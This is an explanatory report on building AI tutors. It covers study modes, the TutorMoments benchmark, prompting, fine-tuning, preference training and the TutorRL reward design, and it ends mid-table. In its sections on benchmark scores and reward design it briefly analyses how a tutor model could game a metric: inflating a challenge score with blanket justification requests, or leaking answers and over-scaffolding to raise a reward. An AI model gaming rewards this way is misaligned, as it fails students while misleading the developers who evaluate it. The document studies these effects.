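Administrators of some ChatGPT Edu workspaces (accounts run by a school or university) can now require study mode in regular conversations, so that students cannot turn it off. The requirement does not apply to custom chatbots or Projects (ChatGPT's folders for related chats). Study hours do not affect conversations that have already started. In August 2026, Common Sense Media asked how easily a frustrated teenager could get round the homework reminder in the same chat, or find the answer in another mode or while logged out. Better wording wouldn't close these gaps, because a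 system prompt affects only conversations that include it.

Anthropic and Google have similar features, called learning mode in Claude and guided learning in Gemini. In 2025, The Decoder described Claude's learning mode as working much like study mode, with guiding questions, follow-up questions and encouragement to reflect. Both companies still offered these features in May 2026, according to Blockchain.News. It is less clear how much of each feature now comes from instructions and how much from training.

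### Replaying real tutoring sessions

Reviews like those by Furze and Edutopia each cover a handful of conversations. *When Help is Unhelpful* (Zhang, Ross and colleagues, 2026), a project involving the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, reports a much larger test. Its benchmark, TutorMoments, takes moments from real lessons when a tutor had to choose between giving support and asking more of the student, and has a language model make the choice instead.

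The lessons come from a remote tutoring programme in the United States. The released collection has 462 transcripts of sessions with 198 pupils in grades 2 to 7. Most are maths sessions lasting just under an hour. Zhang and colleagues recruited 27 experienced maths educators to read 122 of the transcripts and mark moments where the tutor supported or challenged the pupil, or should have. On average, three or four teachers described the situation at each moment, what the tutor did and how well it worked. They also picked the point at which an AI tutor should take over.

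In one of these descriptions, a pupil had just said they could do the next problem without help, but the tutor led them through every step. The teacher called this over-scaffolding and added that the tutor had lost the chance to find out what the pupil understood.

A language model sorted the teachers' descriptions by what each moment called for, and the majority view determined the moment's category. In support moments, the pupil needed the task to be more accessible. In challenge moments, the pupil was ready for more, such as explaining a correct answer or trying a harder problem alone. Zhang and colleagues call this pushing for rigour. The test uses 260 moments of each kind.

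The model under test receives the whole transcript up to the chosen point and writes three replies, with a simulated student answering in between. To keep the simulated student's mistakes realistic, it can see the original transcript, including what the real pupil went on to say. In pilot runs it still learned unnaturally well, so the scores cover only what the tutor does. Claude Opus 4.8 acts as the judge. It first describes the tutor's actions in the same format as the teachers, and the pipeline then turns its description into yes-or-no labels. Three scores follow:

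- Support: the share of support moments in which the tutor scaffolds without over-scaffolding.
- Challenge: the share of challenge moments in which the tutor asks more of the student without over-scaffolding.
- Restraint: the share of all 520 moments in which the tutor avoids over-scaffolding.

Each model ran with two prompts. The plain prompt told the model that it was an online tutor in a live session and should use everything it knew about great tutoring. The detailed prompt set the goal as deeper understanding, not a correct answer. It described every moment as a choice between adding support and asking more of the student, and named two ways to fail: doing the student's thinking, and accepting a quick correct answer without building on it.

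| Tutor | Support, plain → detailed | Challenge, plain → detailed | Restraint, plain → detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% → 86% | 21% → 83% | 46% → 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57% → 83% | 8% → 79% | 44% → 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% → 90% | 22% → 71% | 55% → 85% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% → 88% | 16% → 65% | 60% → 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% → 71% | 9% → 49% | 38% → 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27% → 77% | 5% → 53% | 17% → 67% |
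| GPT-5.4 mini | 18% → 74% | 2% → 40% | 19% → 60% |
| Human tutors | 46% | 18% | 50% |

With the plain prompt, the models mostly helped too much. GPT-5.5, a leading model released in April 2026, over-scaffolded in 83% of moments. Its challenge score was 5%, mainly because it almost never held back when the student was ready to go on alone. It showed restraint in 90 of the 520 moments. At least 70 of those were support moments, because it passed that many, so at most 20 were challenge moments. In 12 of these, it did ask more of the student.

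The human figures are only a reference point. The teachers were told to look for ineffective tutoring, so the test contains unusually many moments that the original tutor handled badly.

### What the detailed prompt changed

Every model improved on every score. This is the study's most useful result for a developer, since the improvement took only a page of text. But the models that did best, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, needed more than ten seconds per reply on average, which is a long wait in a live lesson.

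The type of help also changed. With the plain prompt, explaining made up between 13% and 34% of a model's actions, compared with 18% for the human tutors, and leading questions made up another 16% to 23%, compared with 10%. With the detailed prompt, most models explained less and asked students to justify their answers about three to five times as often as the human tutors did. In challenge moments, asking for justifications was nearly the only way they adjusted. For example, a student who had easily solved 3x + 5 = 17 would probably be asked why they subtracted 5, when it might have been better to give them a harder equation or let them do the next one uninterrupted.

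A tutor could also raise its challenge score by asking for justifications everywhere, whether or not the student is ready. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues compared each tutor's mix of actions in support moments with its mix in challenge moments, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(S‖C) = Σ S(a) × log(S(a) / C(a))

S(a) is the share of action a, such as explaining, among everything the tutor does in support moments, and C(a) is its share in challenge moments. The sum runs over all types of action. D is 0 when the two mixes of actions are identical, and it grows as they differ more. For example, if a tutor only explains or questions, and explains 65% of the time in support moments and 35% in challenge moments, its D is about 0.19 with natural logarithms. The human tutors scored 0.18.

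Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.14 with the plain prompt to 0.31 with the detailed one, so it distinguished more between the two situations. GPT-5.5 rose from 0.05 to 0.12, still below the human tutors. Claude Opus 4.8 barely changed, from 0.17 to 0.18, although its challenge score rose from 21% to 83%. It seems to have become more demanding in general without getting much better at telling the situations apart. Prompting may therefore change a tutor's overall style more easily than it improves contingency, which means responding to what the student has just shown.

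The size of the improvement also depends on the judge, and there are reasons to be careful with it:

- The detailed prompt warns against much the same faults that the judge's instructions list, such as helping before the student has shown a need. Zhang and colleagues call it "evaluation-aware" for this reason. The gain is good evidence that models follow teaching instructions, and weaker evidence that they teach better.
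- The judge knows whether the teachers thought a moment called for support or challenge. This could make it quicker to call any help in a challenge moment excessive.
- When Zhang and colleagues compared the judge with teachers on human lessons, it found only 55% of the cases in which the tutor had asked more of the student.
- Where the judge reported over-scaffolding in those lessons, at least one teacher had reported it too in 72% of cases, but two or more had done so in only 36%. It may be stricter than most teachers, in which case the true rates of over-scaffolding are lower than the table suggests.

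None of this is likely to account for a rise from 5% to 53%, but small differences between models in the table don't mean much. Zhang and colleagues also haven't tested whether real students learn more from the tutors that score well.

### Putting teaching into words

Jurenka and colleagues had tried prompting two years earlier and concluded that it was unsuitable for most of what a tutor has to do. Their main objection is that whoever writes the prompt has to specify what the tutor should do and avoid, when, and all the exceptions. They compare this with intelligent tutoring systems, older teaching software that follows rules written by experts. A prompted language model is quicker to build and handles far more topics, but in their view it is also limited to the teaching knowledge that somebody has managed to write down. It was easy to tell the model to ask for the student's grade and adjust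 its vocabulary, and this worked well, but most of what good teachers do turned out to be too subtle to write down.

They also found prompted behaviour unreliable. They think instructions can move a model only so far from its trained behaviour, and that a tutor that teaches well in some conversations and badly in others cannot offer every student a consistent standard.

These conclusions come from work with Gemini 1.0 and its predecessors, and Jurenka and colleagues already noted that each new model was easier to control through prompts. The TutorMoments results suggest that their first objection was too strong. The detailed prompt described a balance in general terms without listing every exception, and the models filled in much of the rest. They evidently contain more knowledge about teaching than their responses reflect when the prompt only tells them to tutor. The worry about reliability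 has held up better, since GPT-5.5 still over-scaffolded in a third of the moments with the detailed prompt.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that prompting alone is not enough to produce consistently appropriate decisions. That goes a little beyond their evidence, because they tried only one detailed prompt, and a better one might produce appropriate decisions more consistently. Adding more rules may not help, though, because they cite earlier work in which models were less likely to satisfy all their instructions as the number of instructions grew.

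Better wording also cannot remove disagreement among teachers. The teachers in their data easily explained their judgement of a particular moment, in about 80 words each time. But when several of them judged whether the same moment was right for support, they all agreed in only 68% of cases, and for challenge in 63%. Some of the disagreement may come from teachers having slightly different points in the conversation in mind. The rest suggests that for many moments there is no single rule to put in a prompt. A teacher can still write their own preferences into the prompt, and can use examples where a rule is hard to write, as in the last row of the prompt for the equation.

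Jurenka and colleagues reserved prompts for superficial characteristics and user preferences. They shaped the teaching itself by training on example conversations, some of which teachers helped to write.

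## Fine-tuning on tutoring dialogues and teaching instructions

Supervised fine-tuning is further training in which a model learns to imitate example replies. The developer collects replies by good tutors and adjusts the model's weights until it is likely to write the same replies in the same situations. Pre-training works the same way, so the main difference is the data.

### What one training example looks like

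A tutoring conversation yields one training example for each tutor turn. The example pairs a context, which is everything before that turn, with a target, the turn itself. For the student who rewrote 3x + 5 = 17 as 3x = 22, the context might be the equation and the student's line, and the target "How did you get the 22?" The conversations in *ConvoLearn* (Sharma, Pea and Subramonyam, 2026) are about earth science and have about twenty turns, half by a teacher and half by a simulated student, so each gives about ten examples.

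The loss measures how poorly the model predicts the target. It is the negative logarithm of the target's probability, which turns the product of token probabilities into a sum:

loss = −[log P(t₁ | context) + log P(t₂ | context, t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | context, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)]

Suppose the model would normally start with "Subtract" and gives "How" a probability of only 0.05. With natural logarithms, "How" then adds 3.0 to the loss. Once training has raised its probability to 0.6, it adds 0.5. The training software calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, moves it slightly that way, and repeats this with more examples. Macina and colleagues went through the MathDial training data ten times.

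Changing billions of weights takes a lot of computing power, so many projects keep the original weights fixed and train a much smaller set of additional weights. Sharma and colleagues trained models with seven or eight billion weights this way on a single graphics processor.

The fine-tuning loss measures how closely the model matches the teacher's wording, rather than how well it teaches. If the teacher wrote "How did you get the 22?", the model gets little credit for "What made you write 22?", even though it is just as good a question. The loss also doesn't depend on how the reply affected the student, so a reply that left the student confused counts as much as one that helped, unless someone removes it from the data.

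### Why imitation gives an average tutor

Suppose 100 teachers see the line 3x = 22. Sixty ask how the student got it, thirty give a hint and ten write out the correct line. If the model gives these three replies the probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃, its average loss is

−(0.6 log q₁ + 0.3 log q₂ + 0.1 log q₃)

The average loss is lowest, at 0.90, when the model's probabilities match the teachers' proportions, which are 0.6 for the question and 0.3 and 0.1 for the other two replies. A model that asks the question 98% of the time and gives each of the other replies 1% of the time has a loss of 1.85. That model may be the better tutor, but training moves its probabilities back towards the teachers' proportions.

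The trained model therefore writes out the correct line about one time in ten, because one teacher in ten did. Those teachers may have had good reasons, such as the lesson being nearly over or the student having been stuck on the same step the day before. If the reason isn't in the context, the model cannot learn it, and will write out the line at random where the teacher chose to. In this sense, imitation produces an average tutor, which varies its responses as the teachers did but without their judgement.

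The developer can reduce this problem by adding context that explains the choice. If each example carries a label such as "focusing" or "hint", the label predicts what kind of reply follows, so the model can lower its loss by using the label. Macina and colleagues did this with the labels that their teachers had to choose before writing each message. The label lets a teacher request the next move, although the main results do not include how often the model made the requested move.

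### Where the example dialogues come from

Good tutoring dialogues are scarce, partly because recording real lessons raises privacy concerns. Macina et al. and Sharma et al. paid teachers to tutor a simulated student. *SocraticLM* (Liu, Huang et al., 2024) had GPT-4 play both tutor and student. *Supervised Fine-Tuning LLMs to Behave as Pedagogical Agents in Programming Education* (Ross, Kansal et al., 2025) used answers from a university course forum to build GuideLM. *TeachLM* (Perczel, Chow and Demszky, 2025) used recordings from Polygence, a company that sells one-to-one tutoring.

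| Project | Who teaches | Who learns | Examples | Models trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathDial | 91 people with teaching experience | Simulated student | 2,861 conversations | Flan-T5 and other small models |
| ConvoLearn | 323 certified teachers | Simulated student | Best 1,250 of 2,134 conversations | Mistral-7B and two similar models |
| SocraticLM | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 35,000 conversations and 22,000 single exchanges | ChatGLM3-6B |
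| GuideLM | Paid teaching assistants | University students | 528 questions with answers | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini |
| TeachLM | Tutors with or studying for advanced degrees | Polygence students | Drawn from over 100,000 hours of tutoring | Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o |

### Teachers with a simulated student

The best-tested MathDial tutor has 780 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Three experts rated 89% of its replies correct, about twice ChatGPT's share in 2023. In 4% of conversations of up to ten turns, it gave the answer before the simulated student found it, as rarely as the human teachers did.

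The trained tutor withheld answers as much as the human teachers did, but the student found the answer less than half as often. The student succeeded in 39% of conversations with the trained tutor, 53% with ChatGPT and 82% with the teachers. Some of ChatGPT's successes may be students repeating an answer they had been given, but a simple program that only asked "What is the next step?" still reached 25%. The trained tutor's replies were also much less like the teachers' on problems that did not appear in the training data.

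Sharma and colleagues wanted their data to cover more than correcting mistakes, so they gave each teacher two teaching techniques to practise from a list of 21, such as asking for evidence or thinking aloud. The software counted keystrokes to catch teachers pasting in AI-written text, and two language models rated every conversation so that weaker conversations could be left out of training.

Researchers trained a scoring model on conversations with a simulated student and applied it to transcripts of real maths lessons, to check whether the conversations contained anything relevant to real teaching. The model's scores correlated with several expert ratings of those lessons at about 0.12 to 0.26. This is some evidence that the simulated conversations and real lessons have something in common, but even the highest correlation accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the ratings.

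Another group of 31 teachers then rated short dialogues on a scale from 1 to 5. The trained Mistral-7B scored 3.49, the far larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3.56, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 3.82. Claude and Gemini had received only a brief instruction naming the kind of teaching wanted, and a detailed prompt might have raised their scores. The teachers did not rate Mistral-7B without the training, so their ratings don't show how much the training added. Sharma and colleagues warn that a model trained by imitation learns the surface form of good tutoring but may not learn when a move is appropriate.

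### Dialogues written by a language model

Liu and colleagues avoided the cost of teachers by giving GPT-4 three roles. A "teacher" guides a "student", who may have no weakness or one of five, such as poor calculation. A "dean" checks each of the teacher's messages before the student sees it. In one example, the student confuses the pages a character read yesterday with those read today, and the teacher asks for 12 times 2. The dean changes the question to how many pages the character read today, which leaves the student to work out the multiplication.

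The trained model beat GPT-4 in blind comparisons by human annotators. Its score was 0.62 on a measure defined as

½ × (1 + (wins − losses) / all comparisons)

GPT-4 scores 0.5 by definition, so a score of 0.62 means the trained model won 24 percentage points more of the comparisons than it lost. GPT-4 is long outdated, and the more lasting results come from experiments in which Liu and colleagues removed part of the training data.

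Liu and colleagues found that the mix of training examples strongly affects a tutor. Their full data included 10,000 extra exchanges about wrong answers and 4,000 about right ones. When they left out the 4,000, the share of correct answers that the model recognised fell from 98% to 58%, so a student who gave a correct answer would have a good chance of being told it was wrong. They think the model had learned to expect mistakes.

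Training on dialogues alone also made the model worse at mathematics. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, fell from 62% to 31%, and Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues later reported a similar loss in their comparison of tutors. Liu and colleagues restored the accuracy to 61% by adding a smaller amount of ordinary problem-solving data. For this to work well, each kind of data needed its own instruction. Without separate instructions, the teaching score dropped from 0.62 to 0.02, meaning that the model lost almost every comparison. Presumably it could no longer distinguish messages about a maths problem that called for teaching from those that called for a solution.

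### GuideLM and forum answers

The University of New South Wales gives beginners a C compiler that uses a language model to explain errors. In earlier work, the model gave complete solutions in 48% of cases despite instructions not to. The university's course forum seemed a good source of better examples, since trained and paid teaching assistants answered the questions.

Most of those answers were unsuitable. Vassar, Renzella and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Pedagogical LLMs with Supervised Fine Tuning for Computing Education*, found the quality of their first fine-tuned model unacceptable. Five tutors then each read 500 questions with their answers. They kept an answer only if it was correct, made sense by itself and offered suggestions rather than a full fix. Of the 2,500 answers, 528 passed. About half were incorrect or inappropriate, and most of the rest had nothing to do with programming.

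Ross and colleagues used these 528 pairs to fine-tune GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which cost US$250 in total. They then had both fine-tuned models and both original models explain 400 errors. Half were compile-time errors, which the compiler finds before the program runs, and half were run-time errors, which appear while it is running. They instructed all four models to act as a tutor and not to fix the program or write code. Three academics who knew the course ranked the explanations and marked which of nine properties each one had, without knowing which model had written it.

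The table gives the difference that training made to the share of explanations with each property, in percentage points.

| Property | GPT-4o, compile-time | GPT-4o, run-time | GPT-4o mini, compile-time | GPT-4o mini, run-time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the student something to think about, not the solution (Socratic guidance) | +5.5 | +10.6 | +10.3 | +25.4 |
| Uses few words | +57.2 | +58.4 | +56.6 | +59.2 |
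| Helps too much | −4.8 | −12.7 | −31.7 | −16.2 |
| Is conceptually accurate | −9.0 | −18.3 | −13.8 | −19.7 |
| Contains something inaccurate | +19.3 | +25.4 | +28.3 | +30.3 |
| Makes correct suggestions | −11.0 | −21.8 | −20.0 | −31.7 |
| Is relevant to the error | −8.3 | −15.5 | −10.3 | −19.0 |
| Is relevant to a beginner | −11.0 | −14.1 | −13.1 | −17.6 |
| Is complete | −17.9 | −33.8 | −28.3 | −45.8 |

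Length improved by far the most. Socratic guidance rose by 25.4 points for the smaller model on run-time errors, and by about 8 points on average for GPT-4o. Even so, the academics ranked the trained GPT-4o first for 44.6% of compile-time errors and 32.6% of run-time errors, where chance would give 25%.

Some of the losses come with the style, because a hint is incomplete on purpose, but hints are not meant to be inaccurate. Ross and colleagues call the loss of accuracy slight, but inaccurate statements appeared in 19 to 30 more explanations out of every hundred, and beginners are the least able to notice them. Brevity may be one cause, because a model trained to reply in two sentences has less room to work through the error than one that writes a long explanation.

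Ross and colleagues do not know whether better methods would remove the trade-off. Results from the first version of Google's tutor suggest that the trade-off can at least be small. Jurenka and colleagues checked the factual statements in conversations and found that 93% of the trained tutor's turns were fully correct, compared with 96% for Gemini 1.0 with a tutoring prompt. This difference could be due to chance. Their training data included dialogues built around worked solutions, which probably helped.

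Developers also have to repeat the fine-tuning and the checks each time they move to a newer model. Ross and colleagues say they would ideally get the same teaching without changing the weights.

### Recordings of real tutoring

Perczel and colleagues first spent months refining prompts for a GPT-4 tutor that guided students through projects, and later tried newer models. Every new situation seemed to need another instruction, and even simple behaviours, such as how many questions the tutor asked at once, remained inconsistent. They concluded that the model needed to learn from real lessons.

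Real lessons also need a lot of preparation before they can be used for training. Software transcribed the recordings, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then corrected the grammar, deleted interjections such as "gotcha", and removed or rewrote the tutors' personal stories. The edited transcripts are easier to learn from, but they no longer fully reflect how people teach.

Perczel and colleagues compared tutors on six measures. The human tutors used about 72 words per turn and asked one or two questions at a time, and their students contributed almost 30% of the words. Most models without fine-tuning wrote 150 to 300 words per turn and asked three or four questions at a time, and their students contributed 5% to 15% of the words. Fine-tuning brought the models closer to the human tutors on all six measures and roughly doubled the students' share of the conversation.

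Another model simulated the student in these conversations. Perczel and colleagues fine-tuned it on what real students had said, because a model without this fine-tuning wrote about 66 words per message to GPT-4, while real students wrote about 26.

The order in which the tutor improved fits what the loss measures. It quickly learned to write shorter turns, but took much longer to learn to find out about the student's background and check whether they could code. The trained models still missed a good deal of the background. Perczel and colleagues admit that a model could do well on all six measures by following a few rules in a prompt, and that good scores do not guarantee good teaching. Only team members tested the tutor by hand, and two of the three authors run Polygence.

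The human values are also an average of what Polygence tutors do, and nobody has shown that teaching this way is best. Even if students would learn more by talking half the time, a model that imitated these tutors perfectly would let them talk less than a third of the time.

Jurenka and colleagues were less enthusiastic about human conversations. They had paid tutors and learners to chat online, and found the results uneven and full of remarks such as "looks like our time is up". They trained their final model without this data, using conversations that teachers had written to demonstrate particular behaviours, along with synthetic dialogues and safety examples. The examples with more human input were better at showing style, such as when to pause or encourage, while the more synthetic ones were better at showing how to find and correct mistakes. This doesn't necessarily contradict TeachLM,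 because Polygence students work with one tutor for months on projects that matter to them, rather than chatting with a stranger for pay.

### Training a model to follow teaching instructions

By December 2024, Google's team had dropped its fixed definition of good tutoring and was training a model to follow each developer's instructions. *LearnLM* calls this pedagogical instruction following.

The training examples are still conversations, but each one starts with a different system instruction that describes the teaching in that conversation. For the student who wrote 3x = 22, three examples might look like this:

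| System instruction | Reply to imitate |
|---|---|
| If a line is wrong, ask how the student got it before you help. | "How did you get the 22?" |
| Give one hint for each mistake and let the student do the calculation. | "The left side has 5 added to it. What would undo that?" |
| The student is revising for a test tomorrow. Correct mistakes directly and explain them. | "Subtract 5 from both sides to get 3x = 12, because that undoes the 5 you added to 3x." |

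The instructions in these examples let the model predict each of the three replies, and it gets the lowest loss by following them. Without them, the examples would teach the model to choose among the replies at random. If all three examples began with "You are a helpful tutor", the instruction would not help the model predict the reply, and the model would learn to ignore it. According to *LearnLM*, vague instructions in the training data are counterproductive for this reason.

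The method extends Macina and colleagues' labels, which cover four kinds of message, to anything a developer can describe. An instruction can also be conditional, such as "move to the next topic after three correct answers", so one instruction can specify different behaviour at different points in a lesson.

It also let Google's team mix the teaching examples into Gemini's general training instead of adding them afterwards, which they did partly to keep the model from forgetting its other skills. The model learns to hold back an answer when instructed to and to answer normally otherwise. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, teaching collapsed without separate instructions, which suggests that separating the two behaviours can matter a lot.

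### What the experts preferred in 2024

The team tested the new model, also called LearnLM, on 49 scenarios, each specifying a type of student, a goal and a system instruction. More than 160 people with tutoring experience played the students. Each tried the same scenario with LearnLM and a competitor, without knowing which was which, and both models received the same system instruction. A separate group of more than 220 experts then compared the transcripts, with about three reviewing each pair.

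The experts preferred LearnLM by an average of 31% over GPT-4o, 11% over Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13% over Gemini 1.5 Pro. These figures are average strengths of preference on a seven-point scale, not differences in the share of experts who chose each model. If 100% stands for the strongest possible preference in every rating, 13% is a little over a third of a step from "no preference".

Google built LearnLM from Gemini 1.5 Pro, so comparing the two best shows what the training changed. The experts noticed a modest improvement, but the people who had played the students had no clear preference between the two models, or between LearnLM and Claude. When they preferred LearnLM, they more often mentioned that it stayed on topic, challenged them or did not give the answer away. At least one complained that it held back answers when the student clearly needed them.

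Training LearnLM to follow teaching instructions did not by itself make its turns short. They averaged 174 words, compared with 130 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

All of these models are now old, and Google was testing its own product, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. They also measure experts' opinions, and it takes classroom trials to show whether students learn more from LearnLM.

### LearnLM since 2025

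Google no longer offers LearnLM to developers as a separate model. Google states on a developer page updated in April 2026 that LearnLM's capabilities have been part of Gemini since the 2.5 series. It also says on a product page that educators and experts preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro to competing models for teaching.

The merger means developers don't have to maintain a special model. It also makes the effect of the training hard to measure, since they cannot compare a current Gemini with a version that lacks it. The teaching data may be one reason the two Gemini models showed the most restraint with the plain prompt in the TutorMoments test, though the models differ in many other ways. Both Claude models overtook them with the detailed prompt, so a model can evidently respond well to teaching instructions without LearnLM's data.

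### What this means for control

Fawzi and colleagues object that training leaves the teacher no explicit way to choose the next move, which is a fair criticism of plain imitation. The tutors who selected GuideLM's 528 examples rejected any answer that contained a full fix, so the model had no examples of when a student should get one. It is likely to give another short hint even to a student who has failed three times. A prompt might still change this, since fine-tuning does not remove the model's ability to follow instructions. Ross and colleagues did not test this possibility, and they gave all their models the same instruction.

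Fine-tuning teaches a model to use whatever in the context helps to predict the reply. A model trained on examples that all show the same tutoring style, with nothing in the context to explain it, learns that style as fixed. But if the style varies and an instruction explains the variation, the model learns to change its style when the instruction changes. Training of this kind gives the teacher more control through the prompt, which weakens the usual contrast between flexible prompts and rigid training.

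It is less clear how much control this training gives. LearnLM's experts compared whole conversations, so their preferences do not measure how often a teacher who asks for a focusing question gets one. The instructions in its training data also came at the start of a conversation. If a teacher changes the instruction halfway through a lesson, the earlier replies are still in the context and may pull the model back towards the old style. Training on examples in which the instruction changes partway through could help.

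Instructions that a tutor can follow well or badly are also hard to teach by imitation. "Give a small hint" allows many replies, but an example shows only one of them and doesn't show why another would have given too much away. *LearnLM* reports that supervised fine-tuning improved instruction following somewhat, and that reinforcement learning based on human preferences was significantly more effective. For the reinforcement learning, people judged how closely the model's own replies followed the instruction.

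## Training with preferences and rewards

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model only on examples of good replies. Preference optimisation uses pairs of replies to the same student message and makes the better one more likely, so the model also learns what to avoid. Reinforcement learning needs no example replies. The tutor holds its own conversations, each one gets a numerical score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Both preference optimisation and reinforcement learning rely on a person or another model to judge what counts as better, and a tutor can learn to meet that standard without teaching well.

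### The loss for a pair of replies

For the student who wrote 3x = 22, the better reply might be "How did you get the 22?" and the worse one "Subtract 5 from both sides to get 3x = 12." The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from a model that has already had some supervised fine-tuning and keeps a frozen copy of it as a reference. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, use this loss for each pair:

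loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(better) / P_ref(better)) − log(P(worse) / P_ref(worse))])

P is the probability that the model being trained gives a reply in its context, and P_ref is the probability that the frozen copy gives the same reply. The formula, including σ, resembles the one for the MathTutorBench reward model, but here a reply's score is the change in how likely the tutor is to write it.

At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes the question ten times more likely than it was and the worked line ten times less likely, which raises the bracket to 4.6. With β = 0.5, the loss falls to 0.10 and further training can lower it only slightly, so the model stays fairly close to the reference. With β = 0.1, the loss is still 0.49, so training keeps moving the model away from the reference. Scarlatos and colleagues chose 0.1 because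 they needed a large change in behaviour.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two replies' likelihoods, so training can also lower it by making both replies less likely, provided the worse one's likelihood falls further. Developers can also use such pairs to learn a vector that they add to the model's activations without changing its weights.

### Who decides which reply is better

Sonkar and colleagues used GPT-4 to determine which tutor replies were better. They first had it write tutoring conversations about biology textbook problems. Before each reply, the tutor in these conversations fills in three fields: an evaluation of the student's answer, the action to take (such as giving a hint, or giving the solution after several failed attempts), and the state of the current subproblem. They fine-tuned small models on some of these conversations, then had each small model and GPT-4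 reply to the same student messages. If the two differed in any field, they treated GPT-4's reply as the better one.

DPO raised accuracy over supervised fine-tuning by 13.1 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, from 64% to 77%, and by 8.7 points for Mistral 7B. Accuracy here means filling in the three fields as GPT-4 did, so the gains show closer agreement with GPT-4, not whether students learned more. The DPO models had also trained on 600 more conversations. Over eight rounds of conversation, the fine-tuned Llama's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while the preference-trained versions stayed at about 75%.

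Sonkar and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is higher for text that a model is less likely to write. In Mistral, supervised fine-tuning had already made premature solutions unlikely, raising their perplexity from 2.06 to 5.51. DPO left it at 5.49 and mainly made hints a little more likely. The paper concludes that preference training strongly favours guidance over solutions, but these figures suggest a more modest effect.

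Scarlatos and colleagues wanted the preference to depend on the student. At each point in a MathDial conversation they collected the human teacher's reply and replies from three language models, and scored each one:

score = w × (predicted chance that the student's next answer is correct) + (1 − w) × (rubric score)

A separate model predicted the student's answer, and GPT-4o scored the tutor's reply against a rubric. With w = 0.5, the trained 8B tutor scored 9.37 out of 10 on the rubric, close to GPT-4o's 9.40. The predicted chance of a correct student answer was 0.65 with this tutor, compared with 0.49 with GPT-4o.

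In one example, a student has to find the profit on strawberries that cost $50 a dozen and sell at $30 a half dozen. GPT-4o worked out the profit on half a dozen and asked for the total. The trained tutor asked "how much is $50 divided by 2?", and the predicted chance of a correct answer rose from 0.59 to 0.84. Scarlatos and colleagues consider such questions concrete and manageable, and say that most are more involved than this one. But students are most likely to answer correctly when the question is trivial, so over-scaffolding tends to raise this score.

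The prediction model also only partly represents real students, because language models played the students in MathDial. Two university students ranked replies at 50 points in the conversations. The trained tutor had the best average rank, but their rankings were almost unrelated to each other (correlation of 0.06). Scarlatos and colleagues call the lack of real students their most significant limitation.

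### Pairs that differ in one fault

In *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, GPT-5 wrote a good reply to an incorrect solution, and GPT-4.1 then rewrote it to include one fault: a factual error, a failure to notice the student's mistake, a response to the wrong misconception, a revealed final answer or poor wording. Each fault has its own preference pairs and its own weight, which gives the developer more control over what the tutor learns. The researchers halved the weight of the wording pairs after noticing that many of the "worse" replies were harmless paraphrases.

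They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on tutoring dialogues and then on 29,390 such pairs, and had GPT-5 check 1,000 replies for factual errors. Supervised fine-tuning raised the share of correct replies from 14% to 60%, and DPO on the pairs added almost nothing. The tutor often copied a wrong number from the problem or the student's work, so the researchers made 20,000 more pairs in which the worse reply contained an altered number. The share then rose to 70%. Pairs evidently work well when they target a known fault, but they can also make a tutor less accurate. In GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, DPO lowered the share of correct replies from 84% to 67%.

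These tutors were given the correct solution and told whether the student's answer was right. When given only the conversation, the DPO version of Qwen3-8B was correct only 48% of the time. Developers can often supply a solution, at least for set exercises.

Ten annotators then compared replies in 35 dialogues. They preferred the final tutor to GPT-5 in 54% of comparisons, most often because GPT-5 had revealed the answer. They preferred it to the version with only supervised fine-tuning in 35% of comparisons, though they could also rate a pair equally good or equally poor. This is weak evidence that the preference stage helped. The final tutor also makes factual errors in three out of ten replies, so it is not ready for students.

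### TutorRL, step by step

All these pairs come from fixed collections, so the tutor learns from conversations that it did not steer. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained a tutor on its own conversations with a method called TutorRL. The tutor starts as Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, and the simulated student is Llama-3.1-8B. For each maths problem, training goes through five steps:

1. The tutor and the student hold eight separate conversations about the problem, each up to 16 turns long. At random, either the student opens with an attempt or the tutor speaks first.
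2. After each conversation, the student model writes eight final answers with the conversation in its context. The share that is correct is the solve rate.
3. A judge model reads the conversation twice for answer leakage and twice for style, including whether the tutor talks too much. The conversation passes only if all four verdicts are positive.
4. The software calculates a reward.
5. The software compares the eight rewards and adjusts the tutor's weights.

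Apart from small adjustments for format and length, the reward is

reward = solve rate − λ × (1 if the judge rejects the conversation, otherwise 0)

where λ is a penalty that the developer chooses. Suppose the tutor leaks the solution and the student then gets 6 of 8 final answers right. The reward is 0.75 − λ. If a clean conversation leads to 4 correct answers out of 8, its reward is 0.5. Leaking therefore pays until λ exceeds 0.25.

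The break-even value of λ depends on the problem. On a hard problem, leaking might lead to 8 correct answers out of 8 and a clean conversation to only 1, so λ would have to exceed 0.875 for the clean conversation to get the higher reward. If λ is above 1, a conversation with a leak that the judge catches can never get a higher reward than a clean one, because the solve rate cannot exceed 1.

The update in the last step uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each conversation with the others about the same problem:

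advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes every tutor token in a conversation more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. It does not adjust the student's messages. A good early question therefore becomes less likely if the tutor later leaks the answer.

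The choice of λ affects more than leaks, as an invented group of four conversations illustrates:

| Conversation | Final answers right | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.5 | Advantage, λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
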